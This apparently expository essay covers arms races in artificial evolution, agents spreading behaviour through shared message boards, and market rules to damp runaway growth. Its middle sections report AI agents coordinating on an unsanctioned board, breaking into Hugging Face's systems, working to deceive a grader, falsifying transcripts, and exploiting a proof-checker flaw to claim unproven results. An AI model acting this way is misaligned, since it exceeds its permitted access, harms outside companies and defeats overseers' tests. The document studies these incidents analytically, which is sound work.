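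Some of the examples do not fit the condition that each learner's response harms the other. Trivedi and colleagues cite studies in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. There, each seller's adaptation raises the other's profit, although customers lose.

The condition also applies mainly to learners that rely on old data. A program that counted the visitors who actually came would stop at 5,000 links. Similarly, the hide-and-seek agents trained against opponents that responded to them, so their training rewards already included much of the response.

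Where the condition does hold, it limits growth. In the growth law, it would lower a type's efficiency as the type expands, just as a parasite becomes less efficient when it displaces its hosts.

### Whether the race speeds up

If each improvement sped up the next, each new strategy should take less training to appear than the last. In hide-and-seek, the intervals before the second, third, fourth and fifth phases were about 25, 75, 10 and 270 million games. The 10-million-game interval suggests that a countermove can be much easier to find than the move it counters. Four intervals are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign that the race was speeding up.

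In Digital Red Queen, the champions' behavior changed less and less as the rounds went on, and Kumar and colleagues fitted the change with a logarithmic curve. On such a curve, the change from round 1 to round 2 is as large as the change from round 8 to round 16. The researchers acknowledge that the growing list of opponents explains some of the slowdown.

A race could speed up if success also brought more resources for learning. Leibo and colleagues describe Malthusian reinforcement learning, which has part of this feedback loop because groups of agents grow in proportion to their success. But when resources are limited, members of a larger group also compete more with each other. This competition pushes agents out of poor solutions they have settled into, and also makes their success harder to repeat.

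### Evolutionary activity and the shadow run

Observers could recognize six strategies in hide-and-seek by watching videos. Watching videos is impractical in a world with thousands of evolving programs, where most new variants are accidents that soon disappear. In the early 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed *evolutionary activity statistics* to separate useful novelties from accidental ones.

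The first step of the method is to choose a component to track, such as a gene, a program's complete code or a species. Each component has a counter that goes up for as long as the component exists. Selection removes harmful components early, so a high count suggests a component is useful. But a useless component can last a long time by luck, particularly in a large population with few deaths.

To find out how high counts can get by chance, the experimenter runs a neutral *shadow* of the same world. The shadow has the same mutation rate and the same number of births and deaths at the same times, but the components that reproduce or die are chosen at random. If almost no component in the shadow reaches a count of 500, one that reaches 2,000 in the real run has probably persisted because of selection. Components that pass the threshold set from the shadow run for the first time count as new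 adaptive activity.

Bedau, Packard and colleagues distinguished three patterns:

| Pattern | New components pass the threshold | Diversity and average activity |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptive evolution | No | Make no difference to the result |
| Bounded evolution | Yes, repeatedly | Both level off |
| Unbounded evolution | Yes, repeatedly | At least one keeps growing |

In the late 1990s they applied the test to two artificial worlds, Evita and Bugs, and to the fossil record. In Evita, self-copying programs competed for space, much as in Tierra. In Bugs, simulated creatures searched for food. The fossil record showed unbounded evolution, but neither artificial world did.

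The comparison favors the fossil record in some ways. Nobody can run a shadow of life on Earth, so the researchers had to argue that a group of species rarely leaves fossils unless it is well adapted. Younger rocks also tend to preserve more fossils, which can make diversity appear to grow more than it did. A fossil family contains many species over millions of years, whereas a component in Evita is a single type of program. The difference in patterns is still informative, but it doesn't measure how far the artificial worlds fell short.

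In the early 2000s Alastair Channon reported unbounded activity in Geb, an artificial world in which agents controlled by neural networks fight and reproduce. An artificial system can therefore meet the criterion, but the statistics measure how long new components last, not what they can do, so the result does not show that Geb would produce anything like the variety of living things.

### Why artificial worlds stall

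The simplest explanation for an arms race slowing down is that its world runs out of things to discover. In the experiments of Zaman and colleagues, Avida's hosts could compute only nine logic functions, so even an endless race with parasites could not have produced a tenth. Tierra's programs evolved to become shorter, but they could not shrink below a minimum length. The explanation works less well for Core War, where a program can have up to 100 instructions, each chosen from billions. That allows more than 10^900 programs, and Digital Red Queen slowed after trying a minute fraction of them.

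Another explanation is that agents in artificial worlds cannot change the conditions of life enough. Leibo and colleagues give the example of early photosynthetic organisms, which released the oxygen that allowed oxygen-breathing life to evolve. Hiders can rearrange boxes, but they cannot make new kinds of objects for later agents to use. Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley included this idea in their 2014 list of conditions for open-ended evolution. They required that new individuals create new ways for others to survive and reproduce, and that there be no fixed limit on how complex individuals can become.

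A world may also stall because its inhabitants lose what they have discovered. Leibo and colleagues suggest that other animals have autocurricula too, but that humans accumulate innovations because culture preserves them over many generations. A learning system can preserve old strategies in an archive. Digital Red Queen's archive reduced cycling, but change still slowed, so memory alone is not enough to prevent stalling.

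Finally, a run may be too small. Hide-and-seek agents trained with small batches stopped before the fourth phase, while agents trained with larger batches in the same environment reached the sixth. Someone who saw only the small runs might have concluded that no further phases were possible.

Different experiments can test these explanations. If a stalled run starts progressing again with more training or a larger population, the run was too small. If it progresses only after the experimenter adds new objects or lets agents build them, the environment was limiting it. If matches against old versions show that agents have lost skills, keeping an archive of those versions might help.

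### Open-endedness with language models

Language models seem to remove some of these limits, because they can write programs, tasks and whole environments. Kumar and colleagues mention several recent systems that use them this way, including OMNI-EPIC and the Darwin Gödel Machine. OMNI-EPIC uses language models to write new training environments and judge which are interesting. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, and an archive keeps the variants for later use.

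"Darwin Gödel Machine" (2025) reported that the system's success rate on a set of programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. Versions without the archive or without self-modification did worse, so both features contributed to the gain. But a success rate cannot rise above 100%, so it cannot show that a system would go on producing new kinds of adaptation. OMNI-EPIC uses a language model's judgment instead of testing whether a novelty lasts because it is useful.

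Digital Red Queen has not met Bedau and Packard's standard either. The increase from 1.7% for unselected programs to 89.1% for selected ones is strong evidence that selection produced abilities that the language model alone rarely did. But it doesn't show that new abilities keep appearing, and the slowing change in behavior suggests that they don't.

A shadow run would be possible for all three systems. For Digital Red Queen, the same language model would write and revise the same number of programs, but the researchers would pick each round's champion at random. They could not use the champions as components, because every champion stays on the list of opponents forever, regardless of quality. They could instead track particular tactics or instruction sequences and count how long later champions kept using them.

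Such a control matters more with language models than it did with Evita. Evita's mutations are random, but a language model has learned from human programs and tends to repeat familiar techniques. A technique could therefore keep returning even if it never helped a program win. It would also keep returning in the shadow run, so only techniques that lasted longer under real selection would count as adaptations.

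## Shared records that recruit further agents

A technique can keep reappearing among language-model agents even if it never helps any of them. A shared record makes this more likely, because one agent can write the technique down where others will read it. A language model chooses each step based on the text in its context, which includes whatever its tools have just returned. Suppose an agent lacks a password and leaves a note in a shared folder asking for it. When a second agent lists the folder for its own reasons, the note becomes part of the text it uses to choose its next step. It might answer the note or leave a request of its own. A third agent then finds two notes and also learns from them what the folder can be used for.

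Agents add to the shared record, which changes what later agents do. This loop resembles an autocatalytic set, whose members produce one another, except that the record cannot create agents, so someone has to keep launching them.

### When one post leads to several

Epidemiologists judge whether an infection will spread by its *reproduction number*, R, the average number of people whom one case infects. For a behavior, R is the average number of further adopters that one adopter brings about. If agents pass the behavior on through posts,

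R = readers per day × share of readers who adopt it and post × days the post survives

Suppose 20 agents read each post per day, 4% of them take up the behavior and post about it, and the operator deletes posts after one day. R is 20 × 0.04 × 1 = 0.8, and the first post leads to four others on average before the chain ends. If the operator deletes posts after three days instead, R is 2.4 and the behavior spreads. The table counts the first post's direct recruits as the first generation and assumes that new readers never run out.

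| Readers per day | Share who adopt and post | Days the post survives | R | Average posts in the fifth generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 4% | 3 | 2.4 | 80 |
| 20 | 1% | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 4% | 30 | 6 | 7,800 |

The formula leaves out how long the posting agent runs, because others will still read its post even if it stops a minute later. An agent that shared its tip only in conversation could recruit others only while it ran. All three factors count equally in the formula, but survival has the widest range. An agent may run for hours or days while a file can last for years, so a lasting record usually matters more than a long-lived agent.

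Even with R at 2.4, a chain can fail by chance. There is a 9% chance that none of the first post's 60 readers adopts the behavior, and about a 12% chance that the chain dies out at some point. R also falls as the supply of new readers shrinks. If each agent can adopt only once, R starts at 2.4 and drops below 1 when about 58% of the agents have adopted.

In the formula, each new adopter is recruited by one post. On a shared board, though, a newcomer usually sees many posts at once and might have joined after seeing only the first. The extra posts would then recruit no one, and the number of adopters would rise only as fast as newcomers arrived. The loop reinforces itself only if a busier board attracts more readers or makes each reader more likely to join.

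### A message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

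The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can exploit a specified weakness in a program. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but they all fetched software through the same internal service. Some found they could leave text there for others to read. The table follows METR's account, which relies largely on OpenAI for events before July 7.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
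|---|---|
| May | Agents in training are using improvised message boards by this time |
| June 26 | An agent finds a board where agents with different tasks are helping one another |
| July 4 | Heavy use by agents causes an outage of the shared service |
| July 6 | OpenAI switches to a fresh copy of the service, which erases the board |
| July 7 | OpenAI allows experiments to restart |
| July 8 | Agents start two new boards about five hours apart, and the second becomes the main one |
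| July 11 | Most agents on the main board join the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 12 | Many agents stop running at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

From July 8 to July 13, about 1,200 agents used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

The July 4 outage was a case of overuse, because activity that served individual agents made the service unavailable. METR attributes the outage to the agents' activity as a whole, so messages may have been only part of the load.

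Erasing the board on July 6 deleted every existing post, but agents were posting again about two days later. The deleted posts cannot have recruited these agents. The agent that founded the main board did not know about the board that others had started five hours earlier, so agents invented the practice at least twice within a day. The erasure therefore removed the record but not the conditions that had produced it. It was an accidental version of the removal test for mutually dependent programs, and the agents could replace the missing part themselves.

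### How the board grew

The main board's first message asked for help with a task that its author had concluded was impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted, and within six hours, 76 had. The second three hours added only 23 agents, but they would have added more than the first three if every poster had kept recruiting others at the same rate. By then the board had probably reached most of the running agents that were inclined to use it. METR's data show many more agents joining on July 10 and 11, when OpenAI launched further sets of them. Much of the growth from 76 to about 1,200 may therefore have come from the new readers these launches supplied. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in all, so only a small minority used the board.

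The spread of one habit, creating personal mailboxes, gives clearer evidence of copying. By the evening of July 9, listing the top level of the board returned 14 megabytes of text, so an agent could easily miss a reply. One agent created a separate mailbox for messages to itself and announced it, but no other agent ever posted there. About five hours later, a second agent apparently had the same idea independently, and by July 11 its mailbox held 12 entries, including some of its own. About eight hours after the second agent, a third made a mailbox. Within seven minutes, a fourth agent had inspected the third's mailbox and copied the pattern. The fourth agent's mailbox eventually collected 124 entries. METR identifies this as the earliest clear case of copying. By July 13, agents had used mailboxes for more than 19,000 messages.

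The first mailbox failed through bad luck, which can also end a chain with R above 1. The formula also leaves out crowding, which slows recruitment because each new post makes the older ones harder to find. The mailboxes were a response to this crowding, and they reduced its effect.

Later agents also took up habits from agents that had stopped running. On July 13, one agent posted under another's name by mistake, and agents then began adding cryptographic signatures to prove who wrote each message. At least 19 agents adopted the practice that day. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and began signing their messages too.

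The attack spread much faster than the mailboxes. On the morning of July 11, an agent reported that it had found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and a second agent confirmed it on the board. Participation among agents on the board then rose from about 20% to over 90%. The 4% in the example would be far too low for a post like this one, from which agents with the same problem learned that another agent had made progress.

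Some agents assigned tasks to others. One that inherited the founder's notes and had a much larger budget sent about 20% of all assignments on July 9. Its share had dropped to about 5% by July 11, as it became less active and other coordinators took over. This is the opposite of substrate capture, in which its early influence would have secured it more influence.

### A false belief on the board

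Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the answers the test expected without solving their tasks. They kept looking for something better because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject such answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had.

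The founder passed this belief on as fact to the agent that inherited its notes, and that agent then directed work on deceiving the grader. Hundreds of agents joined that work, and the attack grew out of it. R depends only on whether readers act on a post, not on whether the post is true.

Other errors did not last. One agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would hit the agents' environments, and the others quickly dropped the prediction when the wave did not come. They could test that prediction by waiting, but an agent could test a belief about the grader only by submitting its work, which ended its run. The other agents could then learn from the attempt only if the submitting agent had arranged for information to reach the board afterwards.

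### Motives and refusals

METR had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 hoped to learn about or reach the grader, 89 were looking for solutions or records of other runs, and 66 wanted access to shared systems or credentials. Only 25 had a direct assignment or a role in a division of labor, and 21 wanted to help their peers. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully.

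These figures suggest that most agents joined because they expected the attack to help with their own tasks, not because another agent told them to. But some agents ran experiments that could not benefit them and would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the others would learn something. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

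Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is only one example, but if the reasoning was typical, each agent that joined made the next more likely to join, which would have made the loop self-reinforcing in the strict sense.

A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and avoided it entirely. Another kept using credentials it should not have had, but apparently did not delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, but complied when a fourth vetoed the idea as social engineering. METR's search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some saw no way to do so, and others reported problems to the board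 instead.

Here, as in *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), words such as "hoped" and "believed" refer only to what an agent's written reasoning contains, not to its mental states.

### Limits of the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. These agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out.

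Agents had also falsified parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, though it might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR states that the removals did not matter to its conclusions except where noted.

OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had interacted with the board, so the transcripts can show how those agents behaved, but not why most of the tens of thousands of other agents never used it. The investigation also did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

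### A cheat in a shared library

In the Hugging Face case, agents built a record that nobody had authorized. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind instead gave agents official ways to share their work: a public board, direct messages and a shared library. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes the experiment. The paper appeared on September 3, 2026, according to the technology site tbreak. In the experiment, 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned that cheats would get no credit.

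The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the run started at 11:18 and that the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems by 12:15. One agent then found a flaw in the proof-checking program that let it pass off unproven conjectures as proved. By 12:43, cheating agents had claimed all 34 remaining problems.

The library automatically copied every accepted proof, so an agent that cheated successfully published its method whether it meant to or not. Other agents found the fake proofs while looking for good techniques. *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, a post by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes the researchers as saying that messages between agents then amplified the spread.

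Nine agents cheated without hesitation, and five more cheated after first refusing. These five are the best evidence that the record changed behavior. One of them wrote that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff," because it had seen others cheat without consequences. Each problem also went permanently to the first agent that submitted an accepted proof, so an agent that did not cheat left more problems for those that did. The unsolved problems were a common-pool resource that did not regrow. The cheating stopped when none were left, so it is unknown how many agents would eventually have joined.

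Opposition spread through the same channels. An agent called prover-beta checked some proofs that another agent had asked about, found that they were fake, and warned three others directly. Another agent confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, and posted a public warning. Others joined a boycott or demanded that the organizers take credit away from the agents that cheated. 24 agents opposed the cheating, and 62 never noticed it.

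The opponents outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14 but did not protect the remaining problems. Their warnings could lower the share of readers who adopted the cheat, but the opponents apparently could not delete the fake proofs or block new ones. They sent complaints to a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run. According to The Indian Express, Paglieri and colleagues propose rules that the agents help to make and graduated sanctions, which start mild and become harsher.

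Opposition was much rarer on OpenAI's board. One likely reason is that the cheats at DeepMind took problems away from other agents, whereas the agents at OpenAI expected to benefit from one another's discoveries. The DeepMind agents also had an official place to complain. The two groups ran on different models too, so this comparison can't show how much each difference mattered.

### Seventy agents and a missing key

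In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested which conditions lead agents to start using a message board. They ran 70 agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, each in its own container on an offline network. Half could not finish their task because, according to a note, their decryption key had gone to another agent by mistake. A configuration file listed the board, and no rule forbade using it.

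Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted a request for it. The first request came 62 seconds after the first agent started. All 35 read other agents' posts. In a control run, the same line of the file listed a read-only copy of the software instead. The board was still running, but none of the 70 agents posted.

One line in a file can therefore determine whether agents start using a board. The experiment does not show that posts recruited further posters, because the control removed the listing, not the posts. All 11 agents might have posted on an empty board, in which case R was zero, or the first post might have prompted the other ten. To tell these cases apart, the researchers could show every agent an empty board, whatever the others had written.

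In a later run of 100 agents, Wang and colleagues added a rule against messaging other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key still posted, a larger share than in the first run. The rule probably did not encourage posting. The later prompt also contained a sentence about scoring, which may have increased the pressure to finish.

No agent received its key. Across the runs, none of the 233 agents that held another agent's key opened the board. The replication therefore reproduced the requests for help but not the cooperation that followed at OpenAI.

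### Why the agents cooperated

The agents' organization was spontaneous in the sense that nobody at OpenAI instructed them to build a board, divide up work or sign their messages. But the behavior may still have been present in their training, even though it wasn't in the prompt.

The newsletter Understanding AI argues that OpenAI's models did receive training in cooperation. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has said in interviews that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to pursue goals together. According to Brown, messages from other agents distracted earlier reasoning models, which seemed to prefer working alone. Anthropic reports that agents still struggle to treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals. If models find cooperation difficult without special training, such training is a plausible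 reason for the scale of cooperation at OpenAI. One researcher also told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. Neither Brown's account nor the researcher's shows that this training caused the agents to join the attack.

Impossible tasks are another possible explanation for the cheating. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. METR found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received such a task. Lemieux and Abouzeid connect this to the sociologist Robert Merton's theory that people who have a strong goal but no legitimate way to reach it find their own way. They present the connection as plausible and do not claim to have tested it as a cause.

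Being stuck is neither necessary nor sufficient for posting. In the replication, 24 of the 35 agents without a key did not post. In a separate episode, described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had the ordinary task of retrieving information from the web. These agents may have been stuck too, since some of their posts shared ways around restrictions.

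The explanations fit different parts of the behavior. Agents at OpenAI and in the replication asked for help when they could not finish, and the replication used another company's model, so asking does not depend on OpenAI's training. Training to cooperate is a better explanation for why agents answered requests, worked on other agents' problems and gave up their own chances for the sake of the others. The replication only weakly supports this division, because the agents that held a key could finish their own work and had little reason to open the board. A stronger test would give the same impossible tasks to two versions of a model, one trained with other agents and one trained alone.

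In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) compare such episodes to epidemics. In their account, agents that rarely start an unsafe plan readily continue one they receive. They note, however, that their experiments did not demonstrate an outbreak that spread by itself.

### Copied text and unchanged weights

Only text multiplied on OpenAI's board, because the ExploitGym runs were evaluations, which measure a model without adjusting its weights. An agent that picked up the mailbox habit lost it when its run ended, and a new agent had to read the board or reinvent the habit. The cheat in DeepMind's experiment also spread through the library and messages.

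Training on such runs would add a second, slower loop. If a board helped agents earn reward, reinforcement learning would make later agents more likely to look for boards, trust them and post. In the example where posts last one day, raising the share of adopters from 4% to 6% would raise R from 0.8 to 1.2, so a behavior that used to die out would spread. Erasing the board would not reverse the change, because the learned tendency would be in the weights of every new copy.

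OpenAI may already have trained models in this way without intending to. According to METR, OpenAI says that agents had been using unsanctioned boards in training since May. If boards helped those agents earn reward, the July agents could have started with a tendency to build one. That would help explain why a board returned so soon after the erasure. There is no public evidence that this happened.

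Training could also weaken the behavior if developers reliably detected the use of boards and withheld reward for it. Penalizing agents for mentioning boards in their reasoning would be riskier. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalties on a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor, so the agents might keep using boards but stop mentioning them.

A developer could measure the two loops separately by saving one copy of the model before training and another afterwards. Both copies would get the same impossible tasks, first with an empty board and then with one full of old messages. If the later copy posted more often than the earlier one on the empty board, the cause would be the change in weights from training. If both copies posted more often on the full board than on the empty one, the old messages would be causing the extra posts.

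## Rules and designs that damp the growth

When OpenAI accidentally erased its agents' message board, posting stopped for only about two days, because the agents still had tasks they could not finish and a shared service where they could leave text. To damp a loop for longer, an operator has to change something the agents cannot simply rebuild, such as how large holdings bring further gains, the price of a resource, when agents use it, or the contact between them.

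### Levies, ceilings and resets

Take two equally efficient rivals with a growth exponent of 2, and let s be the first one's share. With an efficiency of 1, the growth law becomes

ds/dt = (2s − 1) s(1 − s)

so whichever rival holds more than half pulls away until it has everything. Now suppose that each passes a fraction m of its holding to the other per unit of time. The first rival loses ms and gains m(1 − s), a net change of −m(2s − 1). Together the two effects give

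ds/dt = (2s − 1)(s(1 − s) − m)

The product s(1 − s) is largest at an equal split, where it is 1/4. If m is above 1/4, the second bracket is negative at every split, so any lead shrinks and the rivals end up equal. If m is below 1/4, a small lead grows until s(1 − s) falls to m.

| Levy m | Final split |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100/0 |
| 0.09 | 90/10 |
| 0.16 | 80/20 |
| 0.21 | 70/30 |
| 0.24 | 60/40 |
| 0.25 or more | 50/50 |

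A weak levy therefore keeps the loser alive, but whoever starts ahead stays ahead. The levy also has to rise as the agents become more efficient. The threshold for keeping two rivals of efficiency k level is k/4, so if both learn to grow twice as fast, a levy of 0.3 that used to be enough becomes too small.

The threshold is much lower when the exponent is close to 1. At p = 1.04, the value in the earlier illustration of wealth and negotiation, a levy of about 0.02 would be enough. At p = 1, size brings no advantage, and a levy mainly protects the less efficient. An agent 40% more efficient than its rival would normally take over, but a levy of 0.25 would hold the weaker agent's share at about 32% indefinitely and keep average efficiency at 1.27 instead of letting it rise to 1.4. An operator who doesn't know p could easily give up this efficiency to prevent a lock-in that would not have happened.

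Reid and colleagues suggest taxation, ceilings, re-allocation and resets of the infrastructure as possible corrections for substrate capture. A ceiling does not slow growth below it. With a ceiling of 60%, the leader in the example would still climb to 60% and stay there, then resume climbing if the operator lifted the ceiling. The same ceiling would also stop a better newcomer from completely replacing a poor incumbent.

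A reset restores near-equality but leaves the exponent at 2. Without a levy, a split of 51/49 grows to 60/40 in about 4.6 units of time. Resetting ten times as precisely, to 50.1/49.9, delays the 60/40 split by only another 4.6 units, because a small lead grows exponentially. The operator would have to keep resetting, and each reset would also erase any lead an agent had earned by being better.

All of these corrections require someone to measure the holdings and move them. Reid and colleagues consider this most feasible for things the infrastructure already records, such as reputation scores, and harder for prices. Nobody appears to have tested any of these corrections on an open population of agents. The two-rival model gives the size of the levy needed, but it assumes that agents cannot hide their holdings or leave for another platform.

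### Everything has an owner

Eric Baum tried to design a market in which an agent could gain only by contributing, whereas a levy corrects holdings after they have become unequal. He started from Holland's bucket brigade, in which a useless rule could collect a share of the payments just by being active at the right moment. According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025), Jürgen Schmidhuber repaired this scheme by requiring that payments between rules neither create nor destroy credit, and Baum then added strict property rights. In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), Baum called the result the Hayek Machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek.

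*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version. Its agents are small programs, each with some money, and one agent at a time owns the whole problem. Each agent simulates what its program would do next, estimates the value of the result, and bids that amount or all its money, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays the previous owner and acts. It then collects any reward from the problem and the next winner's bid.

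An agent with more than ten times the starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself, supplies the copy's capital and takes a share of its profit. Every agent also pays a small tax on the instructions it executes. If an agent's money falls below its starting capital, the system removes the agent and returns the remaining money to its creator.

To see how ownership blocks a parasite, suppose agent B buys the problem for 80 and brings it into a state from which agent C can earn 100. C bids 90, so B makes 10. In the bucket brigade, a useless rule D that was active alongside B would have received half of C's payment. In the Hayek machine, D can get C's payment only by owning the problem, so it has to outbid C. D would then lose money, because it would pay B more than 90 and sell the problem to C for 90.

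Baum and Durdanovic tested the rules by comparing the intact economy with versions that broke them. The main test problem was to copy a stack of colored blocks by moving other blocks one at a time, with no reward until the copy was complete. The intact economy learned to solve almost all random problems with stacks of 200 blocks. Other runs weakened ownership by choosing the winning bidder at random, with higher bids more likely to win. The agents in those runs never got beyond six blocks, even when they had a built-in function that counted the correctly placed blocks.

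The random choice breaks ownership because an owner can no longer refuse a low offer. If D bids 10 against C's 90, D wins one auction in ten. When D wins, it pays B only 10 and can then probably sell to C for 90. D profits without contributing, and B loses 70.

When agents could create money in various ways, they evolved to exploit the source of money instead of solving the hard problems. But when the tax on computing took money out too fast, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents. The tax is therefore useful for removing waste only within a narrow range.

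These rules align the agents' incentives only if the agents bid sensibly. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves, for a different auction, that the best solution for the group is also a Nash equilibrium. This gives learners a reason to stay at that solution once they reach it, but does not guarantee that they will.

### The same market with language models

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a similar economy from LLM agents in *Economy of Minds*. All the agents run on the same model and differ in their prompts, which determine when they bid and what they do if they win. Agents pay rent between tasks and drop out when their wealth falls below zero. Rich agents produce slightly altered copies, and corrected versions replace some of the bankrupt ones.

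On a set of mathematics problems, a population of restricted agents running on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.9% correct across runs, below the 51.9% scored by one unrestricted agent on the same model. The population's best run rose from 15.9% to 57.0%. On financial research questions, the full economy averaged 52.5%. The average fell to 48.0% without auctions and to 26.0% without the corrected replacements, so most of the benefit seems to have come from replacing failed agents.

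Qi and colleagues also tested whether one agent would take over. They added a generalist with access to all the tools to a population of specialists that each had one. The generalist's line multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then shrank back to a single agent, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. The result is encouraging but weak evidence against capture, because each agent's bid is fixed when it is created. A rich agent can have more offspring, but it cannot spend its wealth on winning more auctions, so the market lacks the link from wealth to control that would make capture most likely.

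### Prices for processors and memory

Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s that programs should also pay for the hardware they use. Their paper *Incentive Engineering* argues that in an evolving system, any resource that programs can use without paying encourages parasites. Tierra's operating system, for example, gives every program processor time whether or not it does anything useful.

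In Miller and Drexler's scheme, programs bid for each slice of processor time. A waiting program cannot run, so it cannot raise its bid if the price goes up, and it might wait forever. "Escalators" solve this by raising waiting bids automatically. If the price of a slice is steady at 100 and a program's bid rises by 5 per slice from zero, the program runs about once in 20 slices. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so a program gains nothing by guessing what others will offer and can bid what the time is worth to it.

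Programs rent memory from its owners, and an owner evicts any program that does not pay. A program earns its rent from other programs that use it or pay to keep it available. A ring of programs that refer only to one another has no outside income, so it eventually runs out of money and is evicted. An autocatalytic set would also be evicted if it produced nothing that outsiders would buy, however well its members maintained each other.

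The weak point of charging rent is that when several clients need the same program, each prefers to let the others pay. Dividing the rent equally does not help, because two clients can pose as one by using a middleman. *Incentive Engineering* proposes a surcharge on each later use, which would go to the clients who had paid to keep the program available. This makes paying rent an investment, but the clients then need good estimates of how often they will use the program, and some gain by misstating them.

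Markets of this kind have worked on real computers. Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built one, *Spawn*, for idle processor time on a network of workstations. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* describes an experimental market inside Google, where prices led users to move from congested groups of machines to less congested ones, although some users had much higher engineering costs than others. The buyers were computing jobs or the people responsible for them, so these trials provide little evidence about programs that evolve to exploit a market.

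Prices stop agents from using resources for free, but they don't stop wealthy agents from getting wealthier. If an agent's earnings rise more than proportionally with processor time (p above 1), it will outbid its rivals, earn more and outbid them again. The auction then becomes part of the loop, so an operator might need a levy as well as a price.

### Taking turns

Agents can sometimes reduce over-use without prices or transfers if they can coordinate when to act. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021), up to 64 independent learners fished from one stock. Each agent saw only its own last effort and reward, not the size of the stock or what the others did. The same effort caught more fish when the stock was large, so a group that avoided depleting the stock could still earn little if it kept the stock low.

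The researchers then let all the agents see a number that cycled in a fixed order, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2. The number had no connection to the fish, and the rewards and training method stayed the same. In a group of four, two agents learned to fish on 1 and 3 and the other two on 2 and 4. Without this signal, a comparable group could also preserve the stock, but everyone fished at every step with about 40% effort. In a group of two with a cycle of three numbers, each agent fished on a different number and both rested on the third, which gave the stock time to recover.

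Across all the conditions tested, the signal raised the group's total reward by 258% on average and by 3,306% at most. These increases are so large partly because some groups without the signal exhausted the stock early and earned very little. The signal also widened the range of stock sizes that groups could sustain by 46% on average. When fish were plentiful, the gain in reward eventually fell below 10%, and learning took 14% longer with the signal.

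This result seems to conflict with the server experiment of Ezaki and colleagues, where different random numbers helped language models spread out, but one model did worse when all of them got the same number. Learning probably explains the difference. The fishing agents had separate networks, so each could learn its own response to the shared number over thousands of episodes. Copies of one language model with identical prompts tend to respond to the same number in the same way. Operators of identical agents could give each one a place in the cycle as well as the shared signal.

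Danassis and colleagues found no sustainable behavior in any condition, even with the signal, when they trained agents with another algorithm, DDPG. No group sustained the smallest stocks. Turn-taking also has no built-in penalty for fishing on every number, and a newcomer that did this would benefit from the stock the others had left to recover.

### Rules that a group enforces

Human groups face the same problem with newcomers and rule-breakers. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for a long time, and identified features that the lasting ones tended to share:

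- The users know where the resource ends and who may draw on it.
- The rules fit local conditions, and those who follow them can help to change them.
- Monitors who answer to the users check the resource and how people use it.
- Penalties start small and increase for repeated violations.
- Users can settle disputes cheaply.
- Outside authorities accept the group's right to make its own rules.
- Larger systems consist of smaller groups that manage their own parts.

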